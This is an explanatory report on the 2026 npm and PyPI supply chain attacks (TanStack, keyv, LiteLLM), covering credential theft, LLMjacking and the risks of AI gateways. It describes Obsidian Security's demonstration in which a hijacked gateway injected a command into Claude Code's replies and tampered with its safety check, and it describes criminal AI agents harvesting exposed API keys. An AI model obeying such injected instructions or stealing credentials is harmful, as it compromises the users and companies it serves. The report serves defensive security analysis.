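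Unlike LiteLLM's attacker in October, the attacker at TanStack needed no privileged account. The malicious versions had valid provenance attestations, which are signed statements of which workflow produced them.

Linsley writes that the attack depended on three weaknesses, and that removing any one of them would have stopped it: the job that ran strangers' code, the shared cache, and the release job's exposed token. None of these weaknesses was new. The researcher Adnan Khan had described the cache problem in 2024, and the attacker's code for taking the token was an exact copy of code from a March 2025 attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group also lists unsafe pull-request jobs among the ways TeamPCP broke into projects between February and May 2026.

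TanStack had no alerts for its own releases and learned of the attack from someone outside the project. According to the postmortem, a researcher detected the attack within 20 minutes, but the postmortem's timeline lists the first report at about 19:50, half an hour after the first uploads. TanStack could not remove most of the malicious versions because npm does not let a project remove a version that other packages depend on. It could only deprecate them and ask npm to delete the files, so they stayed available for hours longer.

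Linsley thinks TanStack was lucky that the malware broke the tests, since a more careful attacker might have stayed hidden for hours. But the broken tests may have mattered less than this suggests, because the first public report identified the attack from an unusual dependency in the published packages, which outsiders could see whether or not the tests passed.

TanStack then removed the unsafe jobs, emptied its caches and pinned the GitHub components in its pipeline, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Masiero reports in *After cyberattacks* that TanStack also considered accepting pull requests only from people it had invited. That would block this kind of attack but also turn away the strangers whose contributions open-source projects often rely on.

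### From TanStack to Mistral and Guardrails AI

When someone installed one of the malicious TanStack versions, the malware searched the machine for credentials, then looked up the other packages the victim maintained and published altered versions of those too. *Malicious Compromise of OpenSearch Pre-Release npm Packages* (Coopersmith, 2026) reports that by the next day the attack had affected hundreds of packages on npm and PyPI. They included software from OpenSearch, a search engine project, and UiPath, which makes automation software.

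Published counts of the compromised packages differ. Snyk's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Compromise May 2026* lists 172, and Tenable counts more than 170, with a combined 518 million weekly downloads. Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* (2026) counts more than 400, which may include several versions of the same package. The download figure reflects the packages' normal popularity, and far fewer people would have installed a malicious version in the short time before its removal.

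Mistral (2026) found that the worm had reached a developer's device. The attackers uploaded malicious versions of Mistral's npm packages at about 22:00 UTC on 11 May, less than four hours after the first malicious TanStack releases. These did not work because they referred to a missing file. Soon after midnight, the attackers published a working malicious version, 2.4.6, of `mistralai`, the company's Python library. When a program on Linux loaded the library, the malware downloaded a second program that collected credentials. The release stayed on PyPI for about three hours.

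Mistral normally published its Python library through trusted publishing. GitLab's *Malicious dropper in mistralai 2.4.6 PyPI package* (2026) notes that version 2.4.6 had no matching tag, commit or workflow run and that the upload bypassed the normal process, so PyPI must have accepted some other credential. According to Tenable, the campaign usually got into PyPI through hijacked maintainer accounts. Ultralytics had the same weakness in 2024, when an old token still worked after the project had adopted trusted publishing, because older publishing methods keep working until someone disables them.

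The attackers also published a malicious version of Guardrails AI, `guardrails-ai` 0.10.1, according to SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026). Google's open-source security team describes the malicious code as stealing credentials and spreading to every package it could access in *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), an entry in OSV, an open database of software vulnerabilities and malware. According to Semgrep's analysis, Mini Shai-Hulud had already compromised the AI training library PyTorch Lightning before the TanStack attack. Infosecurity Magazine traces the start of this generation of the malware to packages related to the business software company SAP in April.

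The damage continued after the registries removed the packages. According to Tenable, the TanStack malware leaked the credentials of a developer of Nx Console, a code-editor extension. Attackers used them to publish a malicious copy of the extension, which was available for about 18 minutes. A GitHub employee installed it, and attackers gained access to roughly 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. OpenAI and Mistral also lost internal data in the campaign. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, faced a ransom demand after the TanStack attack. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) concludes that the intruders reached only its GitHub environment, not customers' production systems.

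Tenable attributes all four generations of the worm to TeamPCP, and other security companies agree about the 2026 campaign. It is less certain that the group made the original worm. Tenable says TeamPCP emerged in late 2025, while the first Shai-Hulud appeared in September 2025, and Google's account of the group's package attacks starts in February 2026.

On 12 May, TeamPCP published the worm's source code under an open-source license and offered $1,000 to whoever used it to carry out the largest supply chain attack. Researchers at OX Security soon found four malicious npm packages from other attackers who had used the code. Once the code was public, use of the worm was no longer good evidence that TeamPCP was responsible for an attack.

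### The keyv worm

The next large outbreak began on 4 August 2026 with keyv, a JavaScript library for storing data under simple labels. An attacker took over the GitHub account of its maintainer, Jared Wray, and published malicious versions of ten caching packages, according to Chainguard's *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack*. Caching packages store results so that a program doesn't have to fetch or calculate them again. keyv alone was downloaded more than 600 million times in the month before the attack, according to Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again*.

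The worm then used the npm credentials it stole to spread to more than 400 packages, according to both Elastic and Wiz's *keyv and cacheable npm package hijacked in supply chain attack* (2026). *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages* (2026), an advisory from Singapore's cybersecurity agency, CSA, reports more than 1,300 malicious versions, and a single package can have several. Chainguard found some trackers reporting over 2,200 packages and other files.

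The August worm could publish packages using either stolen tokens or npm's trusted publishing, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-11524*. It also added files to code repositories so that the malware would run when a developer or an AI coding agent opened a copy. This meant someone could be infected without installing a malicious package from npm.

Revoking the stolen credentials could cause more damage. In *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (2026), the security analyst Renato Marinho warned victims that revoking the stolen npm token would activate the harmful part of the malware. According to Tenable, the May version installed a program that checked every minute whether a stolen GitHub token still worked, and deleted files if it didn't. Victims had to find and remove that program before revoking the token, so the attackers still had a working token in the meantime.

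### Why have worms spread further on npm than on PyPI?

Nearly all the packages in the large outbreaks were on npm. As of about 03:05 UTC on 12 May, SafeDep knew of only two PyPI packages from that wave, `mistralai` and `guardrails-ai`.

Part of the explanation is that npm ran install scripts automatically before version 12, so installing a malicious package was enough to start a worm. The malware in `mistralai` ran only when a program loaded the library. A startup file, like the one in the agent-framework attack, removes much of this difference because the malware can run without anyone using the package.

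The speed of a worm also depends on what it finds after it starts running. A rough estimate of the number of new packages that each malicious package infects is:

*machines that run it × share of those machines with usable publishing credentials × packages each set of credentials can publish*

The worm keeps growing without help from the attacker if each infected package leads, on average, to the infection of more than one other package. Suppose 200 machines run a malicious package and 1% of them have usable credentials, so the worm gets two sets. It infects two more packages if each set gives access to one package, or 40 if each gives access to 20.

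JavaScript projects often divide their code into many small packages, so one compromised project can add dozens to the npm total. TanStack had 295 packages on npm, and the attacker published malicious versions of 42 of them through one release job. The `mistralai` upload affected one Python package. Counts of infected packages therefore exaggerate the difference between npm and PyPI.

npm 12 reduces the first number in the formula by blocking install scripts by default. But the keyv worm spread to more than 400 packages only weeks after that version came out. The OSV entry tells people who installed the malicious version with install scripts enabled to treat their systems as fully compromised, so the worm still relied at least partly on those scripts. Many developers and build machines were probably still using older versions of npm, or had allowed scripts to run. The files planted in code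 repositories gave the worm another way to spread, which npm's change does not affect.

Python developers are also exposed to npm worms, because many people write JavaScript and Python on the same computer, where a worm can find PyPI credentials. At Mistral, malicious npm packages and a malicious Python release appeared within hours of each other after a developer's device was infected.

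## What do the malicious releases steal, and what happens to it?

The malicious releases of 2026 mostly stole credentials. Both LiteLLM payloads (the harmful parts of the releases) copied nearly every kind of credential developers keep on their computers, encrypted the copies and sent them to servers the attackers controlled. The number of victims is uncertain, because the large figures in news reports count downloads, or companies the malware may have reached.

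### When does the code in a package run?

Package code can run when someone installs the package, when a program loads it, or, if the package includes a startup file, every time Python starts. The timing determines which machines are at risk.

Code that runs during installation reaches every machine that installs the package, including build machines, which may install all of a project's dependencies but use only a few. The malicious Axios, TanStack and keyv releases used npm's install scripts to run their code this way. This helps worms spread, since build machines often hold publishing credentials.

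Malicious code that runs only when a program loads it (in Python, "imports" it) affects fewer machines. The payload in LiteLLM 1.82.7 was in the gateway code, so someone who used LiteLLM only to send requests from their own program could have installed that version without running the payload. PyPI's incident report says that the March malware "ran on install", which is roughly right for version 1.82.8 but not for 1.82.7.

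Version 1.82.8 used a startup file, which Python runs before the program the user asked for, so starting any Python program set off the malware. Snyk's examples include pip and the background process that a code editor runs to check a programmer's work. A developer who had installed 1.82.8 could therefore trigger the malware by opening an editor to work on an unrelated project. Snyk adds that the maintainers of CPython, the standard version of Python, have acknowledged the security risk of startup files.

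The October release of LiteLLM also ran whenever Python started, as Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft describe in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*. This made it awkward to remove, because many people would check or replace a suspect package with pip, which is itself a Python program and so triggered the malware again. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, repeats LiteLLM's warning not to start with `pip install` on a suspect machine.

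The October payload ran from a startup file, which affects only the Python environment that contains it. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, writes that it ran when any Python process started on the machine, which is slightly too broad because developers often keep a separate environment for each project. This separation gives little protection once the malware is running, because the malware has the user's permissions and can read every other project's files.

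### What the payloads collected

The table compares what analysts found in the two LiteLLM payloads. The March column comes from Wiz's *Three’s a Crowd*. The October column comes mostly from Park's Korean summary, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, which draws on an analysis by Upwind, the security company that first reported the release.

| Stolen material | March | October | What it opens up |
|---|---|---|---|
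| Environment variables | Yes | Yes | Provider keys, database passwords and other secrets of running programs |
| Cloud credentials | Yes | Yes | Stored files, rented computers, other secrets, and the AI models that cloud companies sell |
| Kubernetes settings | Yes | Yes | Control of the programs a company runs on its servers |
| SSH keys | Yes | Yes | Logins to servers and code repositories |
| Build secrets and Docker settings | Yes | Yes | Publishing altered versions of the victim's own software |
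| Cryptocurrency wallets | Yes | Not listed | The money in them |
| Browser passwords and cookies | Not listed | Yes | The victim's accounts on websites |
| Credentials and settings of AI coding tools | Not listed | Yes | The victim's AI accounts, and sometimes services connected to them |
| Hugging Face tokens | Not listed | Yes | Private models and datasets |
| Provider keys in a LiteLLM gateway's database | Not listed | Yes | Every model provider account the gateway uses |

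Both payloads read environment variables. The October malware also read the variables of every other running process it had permission to inspect, so it could have taken an OpenAI key that a developer had given only to a separate chatbot running under the same user account.

The October malware also collected cloud credentials from machines that had none saved on disk. A rented cloud computer can request temporary credentials for its assigned role from an internal service called the metadata service. The malware made the same request, and on Amazon's cloud it then checked that the credentials worked. Companies use temporary credentials partly to avoid leaving permanent keys on their servers, but the thief still got a working login, though one that would expire.

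Kubernetes runs programs across many servers. Its settings file can hold the login for a whole group of servers, so a developer who manages a company's systems from a laptop may have production access stored there. An SSH key is a file that logs its owner into servers without a password. To cancel a stolen key, the victim has to remove it from every server that accepts it, and the thief can still log in to any server the victim forgets.

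Both payloads also searched the history files of typed commands, according to Park and Willison. Developers sometimes type a password into a command, and it can stay in the history for years. Willison reports that the March payload also searched the settings files of several database programs and the folders of nine cryptocurrencies, including Bitcoin, Ethereum and Monero.

Stolen browser cookies can be as serious a loss as saved passwords. A website uses a cookie to recognize someone who has already logged in, so a thief who copies it can sometimes enter the account without the password or the second login step.

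The October malware took credentials and settings for Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cursor, which many programmers use to write code. A thief may be able to use the credentials to get into the victim's paid account. The settings can also contain access tokens for tools that the coding agent uses, such as a code repository or a company database. A token for Hugging Face, a website where people store and share AI models and datasets, can let a thief download private models, and one that permits uploads can let them replace files that other people rely on.

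If the infected program had the address and password of a LiteLLM gateway's database, the October malware copied the provider keys stored there. Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* also reports this. According to Cornelißen, LiteLLM told affected gateway operators to replace all of those provider keys, the gateway's master key and virtual keys, the database password, the machine's cloud role, and anything else in the program's environment.

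An npm worm can spread only if it finds credentials that can publish packages. Those credentials can also give access to much more, as when an attack that began with an Nx Console developer reached GitHub's internal repositories. The October LiteLLM malware collected similar material, including logins for GitHub's command-line program. LiteLLM's attacker had taken over the project with the same kind of token, so a victim who maintained a popular package might have had it taken over next.

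The two payloads seem to have been built for different purposes. Wiz found that the March payload collected data in the same way as the one used against Checkmarx's KICS scanner. The attackers were reusing a general tool for stealing from developers, and LiteLLM was another way to deliver it. The October attacker added a search for LiteLLM's own database and for the accounts of AI tools, which makes that payload much better suited to stealing from AI developers.

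### Encryption and backdoors

Before sending the stolen data, both payloads encrypted it with one key, then encrypted that key with the attacker's public key. Only the matching private key can decrypt the first key, and the attacker never has to put the private key on the victim's machine.

As a result, victims can't tell which credentials were stolen, even from a complete recording of their network traffic. Company logs might show a connection to the attacker's server and how much data went out, but not whether the data included the key to a test account or the login for the main customer database. LiteLLM therefore told October victims to replace every credential the affected machine could reach, even those with no sign of theft.

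The attackers also chose addresses that would look normal in a log. In March, version 1.82.7 sent data to the address imitating Checkmarx, and 1.82.8 sent it to one that contained LiteLLM's name. In October, the data went to the lookalike address litellm.dev. An administrator skimming a LiteLLM server's connections could easily have mistaken this for an update check.

Both attacks left a backdoor, a hidden way for the attacker to run more code on the machine later. According to Wiz, the March payload had one method for ordinary machines and another for Kubernetes, both already used in the attack on KICS. The backdoor fetched its instructions from the fake Checkmarx address.

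The October backdoor worked on Linux and macOS. On Windows the malware stole credentials but didn't install the backdoor, according to Park. Singh describes a background process that ran every hour, read a server's address from a file on GitHub, stole credentials again and then ran whatever code the server supplied. By 22 October the GitHub account holding that file no longer existed, so the backdoor could not find its server, Cornelißen reports. Machines that had contacted the server earlier may already have received other malware, which might not depend on that file.

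Because the malware ran every hour, it could also steal new provider keys that victims saved on an infected computer before cleaning it. By then, a victim might already have considered the key dealt with.

### What happened to the stolen credentials?

Attackers used some of the credentials stolen in March to publish new malware. PyPI traces the malicious telnyx releases, like LiteLLM's, to a publishing token exposed through Trivy. Datadog Security Labs also places an npm worm, CanisterWorm, between the attacks on Trivy and on Checkmarx's software.

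More is known about the thief's next steps in October. Martin reports tests of stolen Amazon logins, meant to show which AI models the accounts could use. The tests had begun by about 16:10 UTC, four and a half hours after the upload and nearly three hours after PyPI quarantined the release at 13:23. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) appeared at 13:41, so a victim who read it immediately had about two and a half hours to cancel their Amazon credentials before the first reported tests.

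That was a tight deadline for a company that first had to find out whether any of its machines had installed the release. Removing the release protected people who hadn't installed it, but those who had were still exposed until they cancelled their credentials.

The Amazon tests and the contents of the October payload fit Wang's finding that the attacker looked mainly for model providers' keys inside LiteLLM's own systems. Cornelißen also mentions that Railway, which hosts other companies' software, disclosed on 21 October that an intruder had accessed customers' environment variables. Railway linked the break-in to a series of attacks on platforms that serve AI providers. That doesn't connect the break-in to the LiteLLM attacker, but access to AI models seems to have become a common target for theft.

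### What is LLMjacking, and what does it cost?

Wiz said the tests of Amazon logins matched LLMjacking, in which criminals run AI models on a victim's account and leave the victim with the bill. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes LLMjacking as the usual concern when a company leaves a LiteLLM gateway open to the internet. The thief might want free use of expensive models or might sell the access. Using someone else's account also hides who is sending the requests.

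A thief needs only a provider key for LLMjacking at the company that issued it. A cloud login can work too, because Amazon, for example, sells access to several companies' models through its Bedrock service. Accounts differ in which models they can use, which explains the tests in October. A login with access to a leading model is worth more to a thief than one that opens an empty storage folder, and the thief can quickly check which kind it is.

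The bill depends on how fast the thief can use the models and how long it takes the victim to notice:

*tokens per second × seconds until the victim stops it × price per token*

Providers charge by the token, which is usually a word or part of one. Suppose a thief keeps 200 requests running at once, each producing 50 tokens a second, on a model that costs $15 per million output tokens. The thief would use 864 million tokens a day, at a cost of about $13,000. If the theft starts on a Friday evening and the victim notices on Monday morning, the bill is over $30,000, not counting the charge for the text the thief sends in. An actual bill could be much smaller or larger.

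If the victim's account has a spending limit of $500 a month, the thief can cost them at most $500 a month, though the victim's own applications also stop working once the limit is reached. Without a firm spending limit, the provider's rate limit may be the only restriction on the thief's use. Large companies usually have higher rate limits and bigger normal bills, which make a theft both more expensive and harder to spot.

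Besides running up a bill, a thief might get the victim's account suspended by asking the model for help with fraud, because the requests appear to come from the victim. A thief who uses a cloud login to run models can also look through the company's stored files. Shriki and a colleague at Wiz therefore examined whether an attacker could get from an exposed LiteLLM gateway into the rest of a company's cloud systems.

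There are no figures for what the October victims paid. According to Martin, no affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

### How many downloads were there?

The most widely quoted count for March is 46,996 downloads. Daniel Hnyk took it from PyPI's public download data in an analysis that FutureSearch published. According to Willison, it covers both malicious versions over the 46 minutes Hnyk believed they were available.

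lilMONSTER, a company that sells security help to small businesses, gives a higher figure and attributes it to PyPI's incident report. It counts more than 119,000 downloads of LiteLLM and telnyx together, and puts the time until PyPI quarantined LiteLLM at 2 hours and 32 minutes. Counted from the first upload at 10:39 UTC, that would put the quarantine at 13:11.

lilMONSTER is a second-hand source, but its timing fits the other evidence better than LiteLLM's estimate of 40 minutes does. The attackers were still trying to drown out the warnings on GitHub at 12:44, which would have had less point if PyPI had already blocked the releases. If the longer period is right, Hnyk's count covers less than a third of it, and 47,000 is too low.

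Wiz's October count of about 49,000 downloads excludes people who got the malware in LiteLLM's container images, which Docker Hub kept distributing for nearly an hour after PyPI quarantined the package. The October downloads came at roughly 480 a minute, compared with 1,020 in Hnyk's count. The rate may have been lower because frameworks such as CrewAI no longer install LiteLLM automatically, but two days of figures aren't enough to establish a trend.

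### Why downloads are not infected machines

Each of these totals includes downloads that infected nobody. Automated services copy new PyPI releases to other servers, and every copy counts as a download even if no one runs it. Many build pipelines also inflate the count by starting each job on an empty machine and downloading everything again, so a single busy company could account for hundreds of downloads in an hour. A machine that downloaded version 1.82.7 may also never have loaded the gateway code that triggered the malware.

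Other effects make the totals too low. Many companies keep an internal copy of the packages they use, so PyPI records one download even though the copy may serve hundreds of the company's computers. One infected machine can also hold credentials for many systems and many people.

The estimated number of victims depends heavily on the assumptions. If 60% of the October downloads were automated copies and each remaining machine or pipeline downloaded the release ten times, the 49,000 downloads would represent about 2,000 separate victims. If only 20% were automated copies and each victim downloaded it twice, there would be nearly 20,000. Both cases are plausible, so Martin's statement that the attack "is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users" is more confident than the download count justifies.

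Many reports of malware in new PyPI packages overstate the harm, since the packages' only downloads may come from automated copying. In *liteLLM compromised?*, a discussion on Python's official forum, one participant complained that reports of malware on the index appear every few months and are "always overblown" because the effect is usually negligible. That criticism applies much less to LiteLLM, which thousands of other packages install for people who really use it. The October tests of stolen Amazon logins also show that the thief got at least some credentials worth trying.

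### Did the March attack reach 2,500 companies?

In August 2026 the threat-intelligence company CloudSEK (2026) said it had identified more than 2,500 organizations that "may have been potentially affected" by the March LiteLLM incident. It also gave a figure of 434,000 software pipelines.

The figure of 434,000 pipelines is hard to reconcile with the download counts. It is more than nine times Hnyk's count and almost four times the 119,000 that lilMONSTER gives for LiteLLM and telnyx together. A pipeline could have got the malicious release from its company's internal copy, without a new download from PyPI, but most of the 434,000 would have to have done so.

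The total may therefore include pipelines that ran the compromised Trivy scanner and never installed LiteLLM. CloudSEK treats the attacks as one chain. In a passage that Cyber Daily quotes, it says that LiteLLM "was never attacked directly" and that the compromised scanner came into LiteLLM's build automatically. A count of everyone along that chain could reasonably be much larger than a count of LiteLLM victims alone.

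In the same passage, CloudSEK states that LiteLLM's build produced and published the two malicious versions, but other investigators found that the attackers uploaded them directly to PyPI. This is a reason for caution about CloudSEK's work.

The estimate also became more definite in news coverage. Willing (2026) describes the organizations as "potentially exposed" in the article, but the headline, *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach*, omits "potentially". Cyber Daily suggests that "potentially everyone who uses the LiteLLM Python library" was affected, but LiteLLM exposed users to the March malware only if they installed or ran one of two specific versions.

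### Most of the sources sell protection

Much of the public information about these attacks comes from companies that sell defences against them. A banner above Socket's report on the October release invites victims of a supply chain attack to call the company's sales team. SafeDep, where Singh works, advertises its tool for blocking malicious packages next to the analysis. CloudSEK announced its estimate in a press release.

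The lists of stolen material are fairly reliable, because several competing companies examined the same files and reached similar results, and anyone who kept a copy of the files can check them. The encryption and the timing of the backdoor can also be checked in the code. Estimates of how many companies lost data are harder to check, since they often depend on private data and on a choice about who counts as affected. Companies that publish these estimates also get better publicity from a large number.

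Advice to customers can also overstate the danger. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* told anyone who had updated on or after 24 March to "assume your keys belong to someone else". That was sensible for readers who weren't sure which version they had that week, but taken literally it also covers people who installed LiteLLM's clean release of 30 March.

The lack of confirmed victims in October is only weak evidence that the harm was small. Companies have good reasons not to announce a breach, and they may not know about one. If someone uses a stolen Amazon login months later, the victim may be unable to trace it to a package that one of its build machines installed and deleted a few minutes later.

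## Does a library that routes model calls concentrate credentials dangerously?

A routing library concentrates credentials when a company runs it as a gateway, but not when it is installed inside an application, where it reads keys the application already has. A gateway is a server that holds every provider key, while the applications hold virtual keys that work only at that server and can have limits. This reduces the damage from an infected application, but an infected gateway does far more damage. In 2026 attackers targeted gateways directly, through default passwords and software flaws as well as malicious releases.

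### Library or gateway?

Developers can import LiteLLM into their own Python code or run it as a separate gateway server, as Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* explains. Woollacott (2026), in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, puts its downloads at 97 million a month, but that figure covers both uses, so it doesn't show how many companies run a gateway.

An application might use LiteLLM as a library to call OpenAI and Anthropic, with a key for each in its environment. Any package the application loads can read both keys. If the developers replaced LiteLLM with the two providers' own client libraries, both keys would still be in the environment, and the application would depend on two publishers instead of one.

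The library does make many applications depend on a single publisher. If forty applications at a company install LiteLLM, anyone who can publish a LiteLLM release has a way into all forty.

### How a request passes through a gateway

Suppose a company's customer-support chatbot uses Anthropic's Claude through a LiteLLM gateway.

1. The chatbot sends its request to the gateway along with its virtual key. It has no Anthropic key.
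2. The gateway looks up the virtual key in its database, which records who owns the key, what it may use and how much it may spend.
3. If the request is within those limits, the gateway attaches the company's Anthropic key and forwards the request.
4. Anthropic bills the company and returns an answer. The gateway records the cost, and sometimes the text, and passes the answer to the chatbot.

The chatbot's machine therefore needs only one secret to use the model, and the gateway holds the rest. According to Obsidian Security, provider keys in the gateway's configuration file or environment variables are in plain text, while LiteLLM encrypts the keys in its database. The server also holds the salt key that decrypts those database keys, the database password and the master key. A gateway in the cloud may also have a cloud role.

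Encrypting the database protects the provider keys from someone who copies only the database. It does little against an intruder who can run code on the server, because the salt key needed to decrypt them is also there. A thief with the master key may not need to decrypt anything, since they can create new virtual keys and run models through the gateway.

### The case for a gateway

A gateway lets a company remove provider keys from most of the machines where malware is likely to run. The malicious releases of 2026 ran on developers' laptops, build machines and ordinary application servers, none of which needs a provider key if the company uses a gateway.

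Budgets limit how much a thief can spend with the keys that remain. In the earlier LLMjacking example, a thief ran up about $13,000 a day on a provider account with no spending limit. If the thief had instead held a virtual key with a $50 daily budget, the gateway would have refused further requests once the day's cost reached $50. If the gateway accepts connections only from the company's own network, a stolen key is useless elsewhere, though a thief with a backdoor on the infected machine could still use it from there. LiteLLM doesn't tie virtual keys to particular machines by default.

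Replacing a leaked provider key is also easier, because the company changes it once, at the gateway, and the applications keep using their virtual keys. If a virtual key is stolen, a jump in spending under that key in the gateway's logs can help identify the application it was stolen from. A LiteLLM post about agents shared by several business units describes keeping these records separately for each unit.

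Providers offer some of this themselves. A company can usually create a separate key for each application and set spending limits in the provider's settings, but it has to do this at every provider and keep the limits consistent.

### The case against

One objection to a gateway is that it becomes the best machine in the company to steal from. Wiz researchers, who ran decoy AI servers for 90 days to study attacks, call this "credential concentration" in *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*. Michael Clark (2026), who directs threat research at the security company Sysdig, writes in *CVE-2026-42208* that a single entry in a gateway's table of credentials often holds an OpenAI key with a monthly limit in the tens of thousands of dollars, an Anthropic key with administrator rights and an Amazon cloud credential. Clark thinks losing that database is closer to losing a cloud account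 than to an ordinary website break-in.

The gateway also handles every conversation. Obsidian Security says these tend to contain personal information, internal support tickets, source code, customer data and pasted passwords. Logs can increase the risk by creating more copies. On 18 March 2026, six days before the first malicious releases, LiteLLM's staff reported a logging fault in gateways with a certain kind of custom check on requests. It could write callers' API keys in plain text into spending records and monitoring systems. Administrators could read the keys in the spending records, and anyone with access to the monitoring system could read them there.

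An intruder who controls the gateway can change the model's answers as well as read them. Researchers at Obsidian Security demonstrated this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, connected through a LiteLLM gateway they had taken over. When the developer typed "hello", the gateway replaced the model's reply with an instruction to run a command and tampered with the automatic safety check meant to review it. Claude Code then ran the command on the developer's machine, giving the researchers remote access.

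A company might move its keys into a gateway to protect them from infected laptops, but a compromised gateway can be used to infect the laptops, which is a bigger problem than the loss of provider keys. The researchers built this attack themselves and don't report criminals using it.

### An example with 40 services and 4 providers

Suppose a company runs 40 services, each using models from 4 providers. Without a gateway, each service has its own key for each provider, for a total of 160. With a gateway, the gateway has 4 provider keys and each service has a virtual key.

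| | No gateway | One gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Keys in use | 160 provider keys | 4 provider keys and 40 virtual keys |
| Malware infects one service | The thief gets 4 provider keys | The thief gets 1 virtual key, with its limits |
| Malware infects the gateway | Not applicable | The thief gets all 4 provider keys, control of all 40 virtual keys, and often conversations and a cloud role |
| Every machine runs the same malicious release | The thief gets all 160 provider keys | The thief gets all 4 provider keys and all 40 virtual keys |

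To compare the two designs, count one service's access to one provider as one unit of loss, so that the company has 160 units to lose. Let *p* be the chance that malware infects a given service within a year, *q* the chance that it infects the gateway, and *f* the value of a stolen virtual key as a fraction of the four provider keys it replaces. The expected losses in a year are roughly:

*without a gateway: 160 × p*

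*with a gateway: 160 × q + 160 × f × p*

The gateway does better on average when *q* is smaller than (1 − *f*) × *p*. If a virtual key is worth a tenth as much to a thief as four provider keys, the gateway has to be at least 10% less likely to be infected than an ordinary service. That shouldn't be hard for a server that does one job and has a team looking after it.

The averages don't show how often losses occur or how large each one is. If *p* and *q* are both 1%, a company without a gateway has about a 33% chance that malware infects at least one of its services during the year, and it usually loses four keys when that happens. A company with a gateway has a 1% chance of losing all its keys at once. Some companies will prefer the smaller, more frequent losses, although they have to notice each one before they can respond.

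The figure of 160 keys also depends on the company using separate keys for each service. If it instead copies the same four keys into every service, there is a 33% chance that malware on at least one service exposes all four accounts. A gateway is clearly safer for that company, unless the gateway is very easy to break into.

All of this assumes that infections are independent, which is wrong for a malicious release of a popular package. If all 40 services and the gateway install the same altered package, the attacker gains access to every provider account under either design. With a gateway, the company would have to replace four provider keys instead of 160, but also the virtual keys and every other credential on the server.

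Whether the gateway is infected depends on which package the attacker alters. A bad release of telnyx, the telephony package, would reach a calling service but not a gateway that doesn't install it, so the thief would get a virtual key. A bad release of LiteLLM might reach only the gateway, if the services send it plain web requests and don't install LiteLLM themselves. The company would then have one infected machine to clean, but that machine would hold every provider key. The October malware copied provider keys out of gateway databases.

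### How well do companies protect their gateways?

The example gives the gateway the same 1% chance of infection as any other service, which is too low for many real gateways. Yaara Shriki and Amitai Cohen of Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM servers that were open to the internet, and about 295 of them (9.6%) accepted the default master key from LiteLLM's documentation or required no login. Anyone who found one of these servers could run models at the owner's expense. A gateway with no login configured also gave every visitor administrator rights until LiteLLM changed this, and the researchers found that administrators could run their own code on the server.

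The scan covered only gateways that outsiders could reach, so its one-in-ten figure doesn't apply to all LiteLLM gateways. Careful companies keep theirs on an internal network, where the scan couldn't reach them. Some of the 295 open gateways were probably test servers with nothing worth stealing, or decoys like the ones that Wiz runs. Even so, Wiz found LiteLLM in about a third of cloud environments, and the 295 could give access to many provider accounts.

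Criminals look for these servers too. CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, described a campaign that Amazon observed through its decoy servers between 3 October and 5 November 2026. The attackers ran AI agents on an open-source security-testing tool. The agents mistook some of the decoys for the service that supplied their AI model, so they sent Amazon their instructions, records of earlier actions and findings.

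The records covered hundreds of targets, according to Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026). The agents looked for gateways and other AI applications open to the internet, took the provider keys stored inside, tested them and put the working ones in a shared pool. The pool was in effect the attackers' own gateway, and it supplied the models for further searches, which the victims paid for.

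The agents graded each discovery, ranking a key that only worked below one that led to readable data or a balance they could spend. They gave little value to keys that had been public for more than 30 days. They mostly used simple methods: trying default administrator passwords, claiming installations that nobody had finished setting up, and opening management pages that had no login.

### Which LiteLLM flaws have attackers used?

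An attacker can compromise a gateway through a software flaw even if its master key is strong. CVE-2026-42208 was a flaw in how LiteLLM checked virtual keys. Versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 inserted the submitted key directly into a database query, so an attacker could put SQL commands in the key, an attack known as SQL injection. The query ran before the login check, so the attacker needed only a connection to the gateway, not an account.

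LiteLLM published an advisory in its own code repository on 20 April 2026. The advisory entered GitHub's global database, which feeds many companies' automatic alerts, on 24 April at 16:17 UTC. Sysdig saw the first attempt to use the flaw 36 hours and 7 minutes later, more than five days after LiteLLM's own notice. The headline phrase "within 36 hours of disclosure" is therefore true only if counted from the database entry, but that is the relevant date for the many companies that would have learned of the flaw there.

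The attacker went straight to the three tables that hold virtual keys, provider credentials and the gateway's environment variables, and ignored tables with less valuable contents. Clark takes this as a sign that the attacker had studied LiteLLM's public code or had help from an AI model. In SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*, Clark contrasts this with the malicious releases of March, which collected any credentials they could find. Sysdig saw no sign that the attacker later used a stolen key. This was one attempt, probably by one operator, so it is better evidence of what attackers want than of how many gateways they emptied.

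The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists flaws that attackers have exploited and sets federal agencies a deadline for dealing with each. It added the SQL injection flaw on 8 May with a deadline of 11 May, according to *CVE-2026-42208 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The listing came 12 days after the first attempt Sysdig saw, so a company that waited for it would have responded after exploitation attempts had begun. By September the list included at least three LiteLLM flaws.

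| Flaw | What the attacker needs | What it allows | What attackers did | Added to CISA's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208 | A connection to the gateway | Reading the gateway's database | Searched for stored credentials | 8 May |
| CVE-2026-42271 | A valid key, or a second flaw that gets past the login | Running commands on the server | Installed a cryptocurrency miner | June |
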